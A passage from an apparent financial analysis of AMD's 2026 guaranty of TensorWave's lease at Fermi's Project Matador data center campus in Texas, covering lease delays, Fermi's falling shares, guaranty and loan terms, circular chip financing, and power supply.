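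A 15-year guaranty may cover only part of the rent due over those 15 years. Bofa said in her prepared remarks that the guarantor would support "certain obligations under the lease", but later, answering a question, she said that it would fully guarantee the whole term. Lenders would need to see the contract, because a guarantor might cover every payment, only the base rent, or all payments up to a fixed limit. A $2 billion limit, for example, would cover less than five years of average rent, and a bank would have to decide how much it trusted TensorWave to pay the rest.

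### Conditions and delays

Fermi called the lease binding, but it also had a closing date. In a commercial contract, this is usually the deadline for meeting certain conditions before the main obligations take effect. If the two sides miss it, they generally have to agree on an extension, or one of them may be free to leave. Haas acknowledged on the August call that Fermi still had to "complete the current customer agreement".

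He also said that Fermi would announce the guarantor, then arrange project finance, and only after that move everything to the site and prepare to deliver power. Jacobo Ortiz, the chief operating officer, said his team was ready to begin construction as soon as the finance was in place. So a delay in the guaranty would delay both the loan and construction.

Texas Tech's conditions may also have mattered. Fermi's ground lease originally required it to sign a hyperscaler and secure firm financing before starting the first phase of construction. TensorWave is not a hyperscaler in the usual sense, so Fermi would need the university system to accept it as one, unless the two parties had already relaxed the requirement.

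Fermi's early statements suggested that the guaranty was nearly finished. When Fermi announced the lease on 11 August, Haas spoke of a "committed partner ecosystem" that included guarantors and financing providers. Two days later, Bofa said that Fermi was still finalizing the guaranty and expected to name the guarantor "in the coming days".

On 22 September, almost six weeks after the call, Fermi announced that it and TensorWave had moved the closing date to 31 October. Fermi presented the change as a sign that both sides were committed to the lease and said that talks on the guaranty were continuing. This was partly true, since a tenant that wanted to leave could have let the date pass. But the announcement also confirmed that the prospective guarantor, which Fermi had hoped to name in August, had still not agreed to final terms.

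AMD's agreement on 13 October came two months after Fermi had said to expect an announcement within days. The negotiations may have been slow for ordinary reasons. A company that guarantees a young company's rent until the 2040s has to settle how much it will pay, what counts as a default, and whether it can take over the building or find another tenant if TensorWave fails. The lenders need to approve these terms, because a guaranty with too many exceptions is of no use to them.

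The delay also shortened the time left to build. Fermi had wanted to start collecting rent around the end of September 2027, a little over 13 months after the August call. Closing the lease on 31 October would leave 11 months, and Fermi still had to arrange the loan. A Stifel analyst had asked what Fermi might owe for late delivery. Bofa answered that the company had reduced the risk by matching the delivery dates for the power and the building and by choosing a contractor that could meet them, but she gave no figure for penalties.

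It is less certain whether the lease remained in force. In December, Cape Fear Advisors described a non-binding letter of intent as the only tenant document at Fermi's campus, which conflicts with Fermi's August account of a binding lease. The lease may have lapsed since then, or Cape Fear Advisors may have relied on an outdated description.

### The fall in Fermi's shares

Fermi's shares rose 21 percent to about $7 on 11 August after the company signed the lease, according to *Fermi Stock Surges 21% After Signing Multi-Billion-Dollar Data Center Lease Agreement* (Raghunath, 2026). They reached about $7.60 the next day, then fell 9 percent to $6.92 in early trading on 13 August. *Fermi Energy Slides 9% as Q2 Earnings Reaction Deepens* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) attributes the drop to the second-quarter results, which Fermi had published that morning. Fermi's executives had also begun their call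 45 minutes before the shares were quoted at $6.92, so some investors may have been reacting to the news that the guaranty was unfinished.

By 14 October the shares were at $3.16, less than half their price two months earlier. The delay in finding a guarantor is the most obvious cause. Investors who had bought because of the lease had good reason to sell when the closing date moved.

That can't easily account for the whole fall. The shares had traded at about $5.80 just before Fermi announced the lease. If investors had simply stopped believing in the lease, the price might have returned to roughly that level, or somewhat lower if they had already been expecting a tenant. Instead it fell another 45 percent.

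Fermi's need for cash probably made the delay more damaging. Bleeker (2026), in *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO*, warned on the day of the results that the company's limited cash was more pressing than celebrating its new tenant. Fermi's cash had fallen by about $150 million in the second quarter. At that rate, its June cash plus the proceeds of the July notes would last about nine months, until the spring of 2027, but the first rent was not due until that autumn.

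Each month without a guarantor therefore made it more likely that Fermi would have to sell new shares to keep operating, and it would have to sell more of them if the price fell. Raising $300 million would take about 43 million shares at $7 each, but about 95 million at $3.16, or 15 percent of the shares outstanding in June. The founder's campaign against the board, which continued through September, gave investors another reason not to invest.

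## What AMD agreed to in October 2026

In a deal with Fermi on 13 October 2026, AMD agreed to provide credit support for the first data center at Project Matador, a 222-megawatt building that TensorWave has leased. AMD and Fermi also signed a strategic agreement about later phases, which would bring the total to about 650 megawatts. Only the credit support appears to expose AMD to a large payment.

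The deal came 18 days before the deadline that Fermi and TensorWave had set for closing the lease.

### One guaranteed building and plans for two more

ServerNews reports that AMD will back the first phase of construction with guarantees, which should reduce the risk for investors. Fermi describes the other agreement as a strategic partnership that sets the parameters for cooperation on the second and third phases. ServerNews does not mention any promise by AMD to guarantee, rent or pay for those later buildings.

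Companies often sign a framework agreement when they want to settle their roles before they know prices or dates. It can include some binding promises, such as to negotiate only with each other for a year. But US courts generally won't enforce a promise to agree later on essential terms, so AMD can probably wait until Fermi has a lease for a second building before deciding whether to guarantee that lease.

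AMD has good reason to keep that choice. If TensorWave rented all 650 megawatts at the same rate as the first building, it would owe about $19 billion over 15 years, almost three times the $6.5 billion in the current lease. By waiting, AMD can see whether Fermi delivers the first building and whether TensorWave pays the rent.

The 650-megawatt total matches the expansion rights in TensorWave's lease, so the later phases are probably the two buildings that TensorWave has an option to rent. AMD has no known duty to support those phases.

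It is also unclear how firmly AMD has committed to the first building. A "credit support agreement" can be a guaranty, or a contract in which a company promises to sign a guaranty once the other side has met certain conditions. ServerNews does not specify which kind AMD signed. A lender would want the signed guaranty before paying out any money.

### Whose obligations AMD covers

According to ServerNews, AMD in effect guarantees Fermi's obligations. Fermi's earlier statements suggest that AMD is covering TensorWave's obligations instead, which would be a much narrower promise.

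If AMD guarantees TensorWave's rent, it owes nothing until Fermi has delivered space that TensorWave must pay for, so a bank lending to Fermi would bear the risk that Fermi never finishes the building. If AMD guaranteed Fermi's debts instead, the bank could collect from AMD even if Fermi ran out of money halfway through construction.

The evidence suggests that AMD's support covers TensorWave's rent rather than Fermi's debts. In August, Bofa spoke of support for "certain obligations under the lease", and under a lease it is mainly the tenant who owes money. In September, Fermi linked the guaranty talks to the postponed closing of the TensorWave lease, which it would have had less reason to do if the talks had been about its own borrowing. AMD also made its agreement with Fermi, which TensorWave will owe rent, whereas a guaranty of Fermi's debts would normally be a promise to Fermi's lenders.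 In August, Fermi had planned to arrange the loan only after it had a guarantor.

AMD could in theory have guaranteed Fermi's obligations as landlord, such as delivering the building on time, but that would protect TensorWave if Fermi failed to meet them and do little to help Fermi borrow. The terms may also have changed between August and October, with AMD agreeing to cover more than Fermi had originally asked for.

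ServerNews' description may be loose. AMD's guarantee of TensorWave's rent makes it more likely that Fermi can repay the bank, so it indirectly supports Fermi's obligations, although the bank could not demand that AMD repay the loan.

### The missing terms

ServerNews does not report any limit on what AMD might have to pay, how long the guaranty lasts, what would trigger a payment, what fee AMD receives, whether AMD could take over the building or find another tenant, or what conditions Fermi must meet. Each of these terms affects how much a bank would lend.

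Bofa said in August that the guaranty would last 15 years. That is the best indication of its duration, but AMD may have negotiated a shorter period since then. A lender could accept a shorter guaranty if Fermi agreed to repay the loan before the guaranty ended, which would raise Fermi's annual payments.

How much Fermi could borrow also depends on whether AMD guarantees TensorWave's fixed power charge as well as the base rent. Power equipment makes up about a quarter of the project's cost, going by the ranges Fermi gave in August. If the fixed power charge is also a quarter of the $433 million that Fermi expects in an average year, a guarantee of the base rent alone would cover about $325 million a year. At 7 percent interest and a coverage ratio of 1.3, a bank that counted only the guaranteed income would lend about $2.3 billion over 15 years, compared with $3.0 billion if AMD guaranteed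 both charges.

The trigger determines how quickly the money arrives. A guaranty of payment lets the landlord turn to the guarantor as soon as the tenant defaults, while a guaranty of collection requires the landlord to first try to recover the money from the tenant, which can take years if the tenant is bankrupt. Lenders strongly prefer a guaranty of payment. They usually also want a reserve account, typically holding several months of loan payments, to cover any delay. For a $2 billion loan at 7 percent, repaid in equal annual amounts over 15 years, a six-month reserve would be about $110 million.

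AMD would also want some control over the building if it had to pay for it. A guarantor can ask for the right to correct a tenant's default, take over the lease or bring in a replacement. Without such rights, AMD could pay hundreds of millions of dollars a year for a data center it was not allowed to use. Lenders often welcome these rights because a guarantor that can use the building has less reason to dispute what it owes. But they want to approve any new tenant, and they don't want a change of tenant to release AMD from its guarantee.

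AMD may have asked for an annual fee or warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). It may also have asked for neither, since it stands to profit from selling chips to TensorWave. A fee would reduce the savings from cheaper borrowing, and warrants would dilute Fermi's or TensorWave's shareholders.

The guaranty's conditions could matter as much as its amount. A guarantor usually owes no more than the tenant does, so if TensorWave cancels the lease because Fermi delivers the building too late, AMD's obligation to cover future rent would normally end too. A lender would examine the lease's delivery deadlines as closely as the guaranty. It might ask TensorWave to give up its right to cancel, or at least to give the lender time to finish the building itself.

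AMD's accounts may eventually show part of this, because US accounting rules generally require a company that guarantees someone else's debts to record a liability for the guarantee's estimated value and disclose the most it could have to pay. But AMD can combine similar guarantees into one figure, so its annual report may not reveal the amount for Project Matador.

### From guaranty to loan to construction

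Fermi and TensorWave must close the lease before a bank will lend against the guaranty, because AMD has no rent to guarantee until the lease is in force.

Fermi can then offer the lease, the guaranty and the building to a lender as security. The lender normally asks the tenant and the guarantor to confirm in writing that their contracts are valid and that they will make payments to an account the lender controls. After that, Fermi could not lower the rent or release AMD without the lender's permission.

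The bank would decide how much to lend by judging the guaranteed part of the rent mainly on AMD's credit and the rest on TensorWave's.

The lender must also be confident that Fermi can finish the building. Lenders usually require a contract with an experienced builder, preferably with a fixed price and completion date, and an independent engineer to check the plans and budget. They often insist that the developer spend its own money first. The builder may have to provide a performance bond, which means an insurer covers some of the losses if the builder doesn't complete the work. These protections would be especially important at Project Matador because a guaranty of TensorWave's rent would not cover the construction period.

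Once Fermi has met these conditions, it can draw on the loan and build the data center. AMD would have no rent to cover until TensorWave received the first part of the building. Fermi depends on the guaranty to build, but AMD never has to pay anything under it if TensorWave pays its rent on time for 15 years.

### How much interest a guaranty could save

For example, if Fermi borrowed $2 billion and AMD's guaranty lowered the interest rate from 10.5 to 7 percent, annual interest on the full loan would fall from $210 million to $140 million. The $70 million saving would equal about 16 percent of the average annual rent.

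CoreWeave's Meta-backed hardware loan differed by 2 to 4 points from most of the loans CoreWeave guaranteed itself, and the assumed reduction is toward the upper end of that range. The difference could be larger or smaller for a building.

Fermi would save less than $70 million a year on average, because it would gradually repay the loan. If it made equal annual payments over 15 years, each payment would be about $220 million at 7 percent and $270 million at 10.5 percent. The total saving would be about $760 million, compared with $1.05 billion if Fermi saved $70 million every year.

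The lower rate would also save Fermi money during construction, which would help because the building would not yet be earning rent. If the lender paid out the $2 billion evenly over a year, Fermi would owe an average of $1 billion and save about $35 million in interest.

AMD's fee would come out of these amounts. An annual fee of 1 percent of the outstanding loan would cost $20 million in the first full year, leaving $50 million of the $70 million. Fermi might accept a much higher fee if it could not get the loan without AMD.

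### What AMD would owe if TensorWave stopped paying

Suppose TensorWave pays $433 million a year for three years and then stops. Twelve years of rent would remain, or about $5.2 billion. If AMD had guaranteed all of the rent with no limit, it could owe up to that amount, probably as each payment fell due.

AMD would owe less if Fermi found another tenant. Texas law requires landlords to make reasonable efforts to relet space that a defaulting tenant has abandoned. If the building stood empty for a year and a new tenant then rented it for 70 percent of the original price, Fermi would lose $433 million in the first year and $130 million in each of the next eleven, or about $1.86 billion in total.

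A cap would limit what AMD has to pay, leaving Fermi and its lenders to cover any amount above it. The table compares an uncapped guaranty with one capped at an assumed $1.5 billion.

| What happens after TensorWave defaults | AMD owes without a cap | AMD owes with a $1.5 billion cap | Loss left to Fermi and its lenders under the cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New tenant after one year at full rent | $0.43 billion | $0.43 billion | none |
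| New tenant after one year at 70 percent of the rent | $1.86 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.36 billion |
| No new tenant | $5.2 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.7 billion |

AMD's losses would be spread over several years after the default. If a new tenant paid 70 percent of the rent, AMD would cover the shortfall for a little over nine years before reaching its $1.5 billion cap. With no new tenant, it would reach the cap in about three and a half years.

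Lenders care more about getting the loan repaid than about the total rent, so they might accept a guaranty from AMD that covers much less than $5.2 billion. After three years of equal annual payments at 7 percent, Fermi would still owe about $1.74 billion of its $2 billion loan. If the building stayed empty and every dollar from AMD went to the lender, a $1.5 billion cap would leave about $600 million of the loan unpaid. A cap of about $2.1 billion would repay the whole loan with interest, if Fermi could pay the building's running costs from other funds. Fermi's shareholders would have less protection than if AMD guaranteed all the rent.

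AMD's guaranty would be especially valuable if TensorWave went bankrupt. When a bankrupt tenant abandons a lease, US bankruptcy law limits the landlord's claim for the remaining years to one year's rent or 15 percent of the remaining rent, whichever is greater, and never more than three years' rent. In this example, Fermi could claim about $780 million from TensorWave, plus any overdue rent, but would probably receive only part of it because other creditors would also have claims. Courts generally do not apply the limit to a solvent guarantor, so Fermi could seek the rest from AMD, up to whatever cap they had agreed.

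AMD could try to recover its payments from TensorWave. But a company that had stopped paying rent would be unlikely to have much left, and its lenders might already have claims on its chips. A right to use the building or choose the next tenant would probably be worth more to AMD.

### What AMD did not promise

ServerNews does not report that AMD bought shares in Fermi or lent it money. AMD owns part of TensorWave but acquired that stake through separate investments. A guaranty alone would not give AMD a share of Fermi's profits or provide Fermi with cash.

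Fermi therefore still had to raise money for the part of the project that a loan would not cover. Based on its August cost estimates, a $2 billion loan would leave $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion unfunded, less whatever Fermi had already spent on generating equipment. Its June cash and July note proceeds totaled only about $474 million, which it also needed to run the company.

AMD has not promised to finish the building either, according to the available accounts. If Fermi ran out of money before finishing it, TensorWave would owe no rent, so AMD would owe nothing under a guaranty of that rent. The lender could take over the site and hire another builder, but it would have to find the money itself. AMD might help in order to sell its chips, but a bank can't count on that when deciding how much to lend.

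Nor does a guaranty bring TensorWave any customers, although AMD would bear some of the cost if TensorWave failed to find enough of them.

### The market's first reaction

Fermi's shares rose 14.46 percent after news of the deal, according to *Fermi shares jump ~14% on AMD credit support deal* (Holloway, 2026). The article appeared on the evening of 13 October, New York time, after the stock market had closed, so the figure probably refers to that day's trading.

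The shares closed at $3.16 on 14 October. If they had closed at about the same price the day before, their price before the announcement was about $2.76. They had been at $28.99 in late October 2025, according to AJ Bell's *Fermi lands tax abatement and turbine deal for power grid*, and at $6.90 on 11 August 2026, when Fermi announced the TensorWave lease, according to Alliance News. On the $2.76 estimate, investors who bought on the day of the lease announcement had lost about 60 percent before AMD's agreement and were still down 54 percent after it.

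A gain of about 40 cents a share would have added roughly $250 million to Fermi's market value, bringing it to about $2 billion. That is a modest gain if investors believed that AMD had removed the last obstacle to a $6.5 billion lease. Some may have already expected the guaranty, which Fermi had been promising since August. Others probably doubted that Fermi could get the loan and finish the building in time, or feared that it would have to sell many new shares to pay its part of the cost.

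The gain did not last. Fermi's shares fell as low as $1.53 in the four weeks before 23 November, when they were at $2.10, according to Earnings Feed's *FRMI*.

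## Why AMD lends its credit, and the dispute over chip makers financing their customers

AMD is probably lending its credit to Project Matador mainly to sell chips. TensorWave expects to install tens of thousands of AMD's Instinct AI chips there. AMD's guaranty helps Fermi raise money for the building that will house them, and AMD pays nothing upfront.

Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier funds its own customers or guarantees their obligations. They worry that it makes sales look stronger than they are and leaves the supplier with heavy losses if the market declines.

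### What the chips are worth against the rent

AMD has not published a price for the chips at Project Matador, but its two largest contracts allow a rough estimate. Meta may buy up to $60 billion of AMD's AI chips over five years, according to Colliander (2026), *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, a Swedish article that draws on Reuters. Meta's agreement covers up to 6 gigawatts, so AMD would earn about $10 billion per gigawatt if the $60 billion pays for all of it. VectorShift's summary of AMD's third-quarter 2025 earnings call puts the potential of OpenAI's 6 gigawatts at well over $100 billion, or at least $16.7 billion per gigawatt. That figure is a projection for investors, so it may be optimistic.

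It is unclear whether these contracts count facility power or IT power, so the table uses both the TensorWave building's 222 megawatts of facility power and its estimated 178 megawatts of IT power. The gross profit figures (revenue minus the cost of making the product) are based on the 54 percent margin for the whole company in AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 27 June. The margin on AI chips alone may be different.

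| AMD's income from the first set of chips | 178 MW | 222 MW |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue at $10 billion per gigawatt | $1.8 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Gross profit at that price | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Revenue at $16.7 billion per gigawatt | $3.0 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Gross profit at that price | $1.6 billion | $2.0 billion |

If AMD has guaranteed all $6.5 billion of the rent, it is risking between 1.8 and 3.7 times the value of the first chips. It would lose the full amount only if TensorWave paid no rent and nobody else leased the building.

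A default after three years is easier to imagine. Under an uncapped guaranty, AMD would then owe about $1.86 billion if Fermi took a year to find a new tenant paying 70 percent of the old rent, and $5.2 billion if it never found one. On the lowest profit estimate, AMD would gain on average if the chance of such a default was below about 52 percent in the milder case, or 18 percent in the worse one. On the highest estimate, AMD would gain in the milder case even if TensorWave was certain to default, and in the worse case if the chance of default was below 38 percent.

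But these odds assume that AMD would not have sold the chips to anyone else. *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps* (Morgan, 2026) reported in July that demand for AI processing exceeded supply and that prices were rising for all the key components. In such a market, AMD could probably find other buyers for many of its chips. If it could have sold half of them elsewhere, the guaranty would add only half as much profit, and AMD could accept only half as much risk.

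The lease's 15-year length helps AMD because TensorWave would probably have to replace its chips at least twice in that time and could buy each new set from AMD. However, AMD would earn its profit on the first set soon after the building opened, while its guaranty could last into the 2040s.

### From share warrants to guaranties

AMD first attracted large customers by offering them its own shares. In October 2025, it announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, and it gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares (AMD, 2025). In February 2026, it gave Meta a warrant of the same size in return for an agreement covering up to 6 gigawatts (AMD, 2026).

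Each company would pay one cent per share. The warrants vest in stages as the customers buy more chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. Meta's last stage requires a share price of $600, according to Colliander.

AMD gets very large orders, and if a customer stops buying, the remaining shares under its warrant don't vest. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost when the deals succeed, because they then own a smaller part of the company. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) values the shares under both warrants at roughly $155 billion, based on a price of about $484 in early November. If fully exercised, the warrants would give OpenAI and Meta about 16 percent of AMD. Meta's half would be worth about $77 billion, more than the $60 billion it may spend on chips. Shareholders may accept this large expense because the warrants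 vest in full only if AMD's shares do well.

With Crusoe, another neocloud, AMD used its credit instead. In February 2026, AMD was set to backstop a $300 million Goldman Sachs loan for Crusoe to buy and install AMD chips, according to Babu's *AMD to backstop $300 million Crusoe loan, The Information reports*. If Crusoe can't find customers, AMD will rent the chips from Crusoe. The backstop let Crusoe borrow at around 6 percent, much less than it would otherwise have paid. AMD gets a sale but loses money if demand for its chips is weak, although it could use the chips it rented.

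The Crusoe deal was much smaller than the Fermi one, and AMD probably took less risk per dollar of sales. Crusoe's chief executive said in 2025 that the company planned to buy $400 million of AMD's new chips. If the loan was for that purchase, AMD supported 75 cents of debt per dollar of chips. At Project Matador, an uncapped guaranty would cover at least $1.75 of rent per dollar of the first chips.

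In the summer, AMD began to put more of its own money into customers. It co-led TensorWave's funding round in June. In July, it agreed to supply the AI developer Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of chips and invest up to $5 billion in the company (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). The deal gives AMD a major customer and a stake that could rise in value, but AMD could lose both its investment and later chip sales if Anthropic does badly. Weeks later, AMD raised $4.75 billion in its largest dollar bond sale (Stanciuc, 2026, *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*).

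Also in July, AMD made a deal with the operator Core Scientific for data center space. BTW Media reports that AMD will secure more than 500 megawatts in the United States for its customers, starting in 2027, and could expand this to 2.5 gigawatts. AMD can then offer customers both chips and a place to run them. It will also receive warrants to buy Core Scientific's shares, subject to commercial conditions.

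AMD loses money if it has to pay for space that no customer wants. BTW Media notes that the two companies did not disclose who would pay for unused capacity, but AMD's accounts suggest that it may bear much of the cost. Between the end of June and its second-quarter filing, AMD signed data center leases that commit it to pay $9.5 billion over up to 16 years, beginning in 2027 and 2028. AMD does not name the landlords, but the dates fit the Core Scientific deal.

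In its October deal with Fermi, AMD gave a guaranty on terms that neither company has published, and got a site that will probably house its chips. AMD will lose money if TensorWave starts owing rent and then defaults. AMD may also have less control over the building than it has over those it leases itself.

Later that month, AMD said it would invest $1 billion in Meta's share offering (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*). Meta buys AMD's chips and can also acquire AMD's shares, so with this investment money now flows between the two companies in both directions.

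Sirois (2026) argues in *Spotlight on Levered Chip Financing Heightens* that Nvidia and AMD are financing chip sales in ways that carry very different risks. AMD's own methods also carry different risks. Warrants cost its shareholders most when AI is booming and AMD's share price is high, while guaranties and leases cost AMD most in a slump, when it can least afford them.

### Nvidia's guaranty in Ohio

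In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for OpenAI's data center site in Ohio, about 16 times the rent Fermi expects from TensorWave. If OpenAI defaults, the landlord can turn to Nvidia only after trying to find another tenant and, if that fails, trying to sell the site.

AMD and Fermi have not announced a similar requirement. In its second-quarter filing, AMD says its lease guaranties typically become payable when a partner defaults. If the Fermi guaranty works this way, AMD would have to pay while Fermi was still looking for a new tenant.

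If the search took two years, AMD would pay about $866 million in rent. Under Nvidia's arrangement, the landlord and its lenders would go without that money for two years, even if the guarantor eventually covered the loss.

That would be hard for Fermi. A $2 billion construction loan at 7 percent would require payments of about $220 million a year, so a bank might want Fermi to keep $440 million in reserve to cover a two-year search. That would have tied up nearly all the cash Fermi had after selling its July notes. A guaranty with Nvidia's conditions might therefore have been little use to Fermi, though it would have been safer for AMD.

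Nvidia's protection also depends on the state of the market. While computing is scarce, a landlord could probably find a new tenant for a data center or sell it quickly. If OpenAI had to stop paying because demand for AI had collapsed, other data centers would probably be empty too, and a sale might bring in little. Nvidia could then owe much of its $105 billion limit.

The two chip makers are also supporting different kinds of tenant. OpenAI uses computing to train and run its own models, which it sells to a very large number of people and businesses. TensorWave rents computing to other companies, so its ability to pay depends on their demand and on whether they prefer AMD chips to a competitor's. AMD's maximum loss is far smaller than Nvidia's, but TensorWave is probably more likely to default than OpenAI.

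### The case against circular financing

Suppose AMD invested $100 million in a neocloud that used the money to buy AMD's chips. AMD would report $100 million in revenue, but it would have supplied the cash itself. At a 54 percent gross margin, it would have spent $46 million making the chips and would own a stake of uncertain value. Investors who saw only the revenue might conclude that demand for the chips was stronger than it was.

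A guaranty creates a weaker version of this problem, because an outside lender supplies the money. The sale is more convincing evidence of demand if the lender has examined the customer's business, but lenders want an investment-grade guarantor partly to avoid that work. At Project Matador, TensorWave will need separate loans for the chips, but AMD's sales there would still depend on AMD's own credit, because it supports the building where the chips would be installed.

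The second objection is that a downturn could force AMD to start making payments just as its own revenue fell. If companies rented less computing, TensorWave would earn less and might default on its rent, while neoclouds would buy fewer chips from AMD. Banks call it wrong-way risk when a guarantor's obligations grow as its ability to meet them shrinks. AMD's investments in its customers would probably lose value at the same time.

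AMD could easily afford the rent on one empty building. Rent at Project Matador averages $433 million a year, and AMD's operations brought in $5.3 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. It would have more trouble if several of its partners failed together. At the end of June, AMD's existing lease guaranties could have cost it up to $4.1 billion. It had also signed data center and other property leases worth $4.5 billion that had not yet begun, and it later signed the $9.5 billion of new leases.

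If AMD spread all these obligations and the Matador rent over the longest terms it has disclosed, it would pay about $1.7 billion a year. That is 16 percent of the cash it would generate in a year at its pace in the first half of 2026, or about 36 percent at its pace in the first half of 2025. This would be an extreme outcome, because some of the leases are probably for AMD's own use and new tenants would take many of the empty buildings. Even then, AMD could probably survive such a slump, but it might have to cut back on research or other investment.

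When AMD invested in TensorWave, Morningstar analyst Brian Colello called Nvidia's relationship with CoreWeave "circular, or perhaps more of a web", according to Parameter. He said people who had lived through the dot-com crash knew the risks of circular deals, but he did not think the same danger was present yet. AMD was also financing its customers on a much smaller scale than Nvidia.

### How well the replies hold up

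Defenders of these deals argue that the demand behind them is real. According to Colliander, Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research told Reuters that incentives had probably helped some of AMD's sales, but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more.

AMD's results give this some support. Its data center revenue rose 107 percent to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, before the OpenAI and Meta warrants affected its accounts. In the third quarter it reached $8.5 billion. These figures include ordinary server processors as well as AI chips, and some of the sales may have gone to customers AMD had helped finance. But AMD's known support for neoclouds was too small to explain most of the growth.

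The next few years' sales will be a harder test. AMD offered shares or an investment to OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic alongside their orders, which total up to 14 gigawatts. No one can know how much the three companies would have bought without these incentives. Strong demand across the industry doesn't guarantee that TensorWave can fill a particular building in Texas. Morgan points out that cloud companies are relying on AI use to keep growing, and that they could build the capacity and then not find customers for it.

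A guaranty exposes AMD to risk even if no one calls on it, so another reply, that it costs nothing until then, is true only of cash. AMD records its lease guaranties as a credit derivative, a contract whose value depends on whether another company pays its debts, and includes changes in their estimated value in its profit or loss. If TensorWave's finances worsened, AMD might therefore have to report a loss before it had paid any rent.

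AMD says the guaranties have not had a material effect on its accounts. It includes them in other long-term liabilities, which totaled $1,458 million at the end of June. Taxes made up $873 million of that, so AMD can have valued the guaranties at no more than $585 million, or about 14 percent of the $4.1 billion maximum. The actual value was probably much lower, because the category covers other things too.

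AMD's warrants can reduce its profit before anyone uses them. In the third quarter, AMD recorded a noncash charge of $1.1 billion, or 66 cents a share, for the OpenAI and Meta warrants, although International Business Times reports that none of them had vested by the end of that quarter. AMD leaves the charge out of its adjusted earnings.

The $4.1 billion figure also leaves out some of AMD's support for its customers. AMD has committed to rent computing capacity from cloud companies, and these commitments shrink if the companies sell the capacity to someone else. The Crusoe backstop would fit this description. AMD combines these commitments with its purchases of chip materials and software into one $30.3 billion total, so outsiders can't tell how much it has promised to neoclouds.

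AMD's guaranties seem to have become important recently. When AMD announced the OpenAI deal in October 2025, it mentioned guaranties in its list of business risks only in connection with the notes of Xilinx, a chip maker it owns. By the Meta announcement in February 2026, it had added a separate risk, its ability to meet financial obligations under guaranties. According to OpenCapital, a financial data site, AMD's maximum exposure under its guaranties had reached $4.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

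Supporters also point out that suppliers have long financed their customers. Car makers lend to their buyers, and aircraft and machinery makers help airlines and builders pay for equipment. This usually works well when a supplier has many customers who are unlikely to default at the same time and can resell what it takes back.

Telecommunications equipment makers are a less reassuring example. In the late 1990s, Lucent, Nortel and others lent large sums to new telephone and internet companies. When many of those customers failed after 2000, the equipment makers lost future sales as well as money on the loans. TensorWave is more like those customers than like a typical car buyer, because it is young, depends on a single fast-growing market, and would probably get into trouble at the same time as its competitors. AMD is better protected than Lucent was in one way, because most of its revenue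 still comes from other customers and it also sells processors for ordinary servers and personal computers.

The Bank of England's November 2026 Financial Stability Report supports the critics' concern that losses could spread. It described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made stress in one area more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank was warning about the whole financial system, so its report is not evidence that AMD's guaranty is bad. But because the guaranty's terms have not been published, AMD's shareholders cannot easily judge how much they could lose at Project Matador.

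Later filings may help show how much of TensorWave's rent AMD has guaranteed. If AMD has guaranteed all of it, its maximum exposure could rise from $4.1 billion to more than $10 billion once the guaranty takes effect. A much smaller increase would suggest that AMD had negotiated a cap or that the guaranty was not yet in force.

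## Power, permits and construction at the site

To hand over the first space to TensorWave in the second half of 2027, Fermi needs one finished part of the building, a working substation and reliable electricity. By August 2026 it had collected a lot of generating equipment but had not announced that any of it was producing power.

Fermi had cleared three million square feet, or about 69 acres, for the first phase, according to Data Center Map's online directory entry, *Project Matador Campus*. The entry also describes grading for the generators and steel reinforcement for the transformer foundations. Its latest dated event is from November 2025, so it probably shows the site before work stopped in early 2026. Modern Power Systems reported that investment in the campus had passed $1.5 billion by August 2026. Much of that had gone into equipment and groundwork, and Fermi had not yet started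 on TensorWave's building.

### Where the electricity would come from

Fermi plans to run the first phase mainly on natural gas, with some power from Xcel Energy's local utility, Southwestern Public Service (SPS). Batteries, solar panels, a second set of gas plants and nuclear reactors would follow. The table shows the progress of each source according to the latest available accounts. The capacities listed for the SGT-800 and F-class turbines are typical of those turbine types, not Fermi's own figures.

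| Source | Capacity | Owner | Latest reported status | Expected date |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Six Siemens SGT-800 gas turbines | 290–370 MW | Fermi | Not yet installed in July 2026 | Part of Fermi's end-2027 target |
| Three F-class gas turbines | 600–780 MW | Fermi | Delivered by August 2026 | Part of Fermi's end-2027 target |
| Other gas turbines, including GE machines | Perhaps a few hundred MW | Fermi | Ordered or delivered | Part of Fermi's end-2027 target |
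| Grid supply from SPS | 86 MW, then 200 MW | SPS | Under contract | First 86 MW in second half of 2026 |
| Fermi's own solar and batteries | Not fixed | Fermi | Planned | None published |
| Hillcore gas plants | About 2.5 GW | Hillcore | Framework agreement only | First 350 MW 24 months after notice to proceed |
| Hillcore solar and batteries | About 100 MW | Hillcore | Framework agreement only | None published |
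| Four nuclear reactors | 4.4 GW | Fermi | Planned | 2030s |

In March 2026, Fermi said it controlled enough equipment for about 1.5 gigawatts of simple-cycle gas power, according to Converge Digest's *Fermi America Resets Timeline for Project Matador*, a summary of the company's annual report. A simple-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine and lets the hot exhaust escape. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel but takes longer to build.

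The 1.5 gigawatts is what the machines could produce once installed. In August, Fermi announced that it had received three F-series turbines, which also added to its equipment but not yet to its working capacity. A turbine in storage still needs a foundation, a gas line, a transformer, controls and several weeks of testing.

The grid connection has also been delayed. Bisnow reported that SPS was originally going to supply 86 megawatts in January 2026 and then gradually increase that to 200. By March, Fermi expected the first 86 megawatts in the second half of the year. It also set a new target of about 2 gigawatts of gas and grid power by the end of 2027, which depended on finding tenants and loans.

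### Could these sources run the first building?

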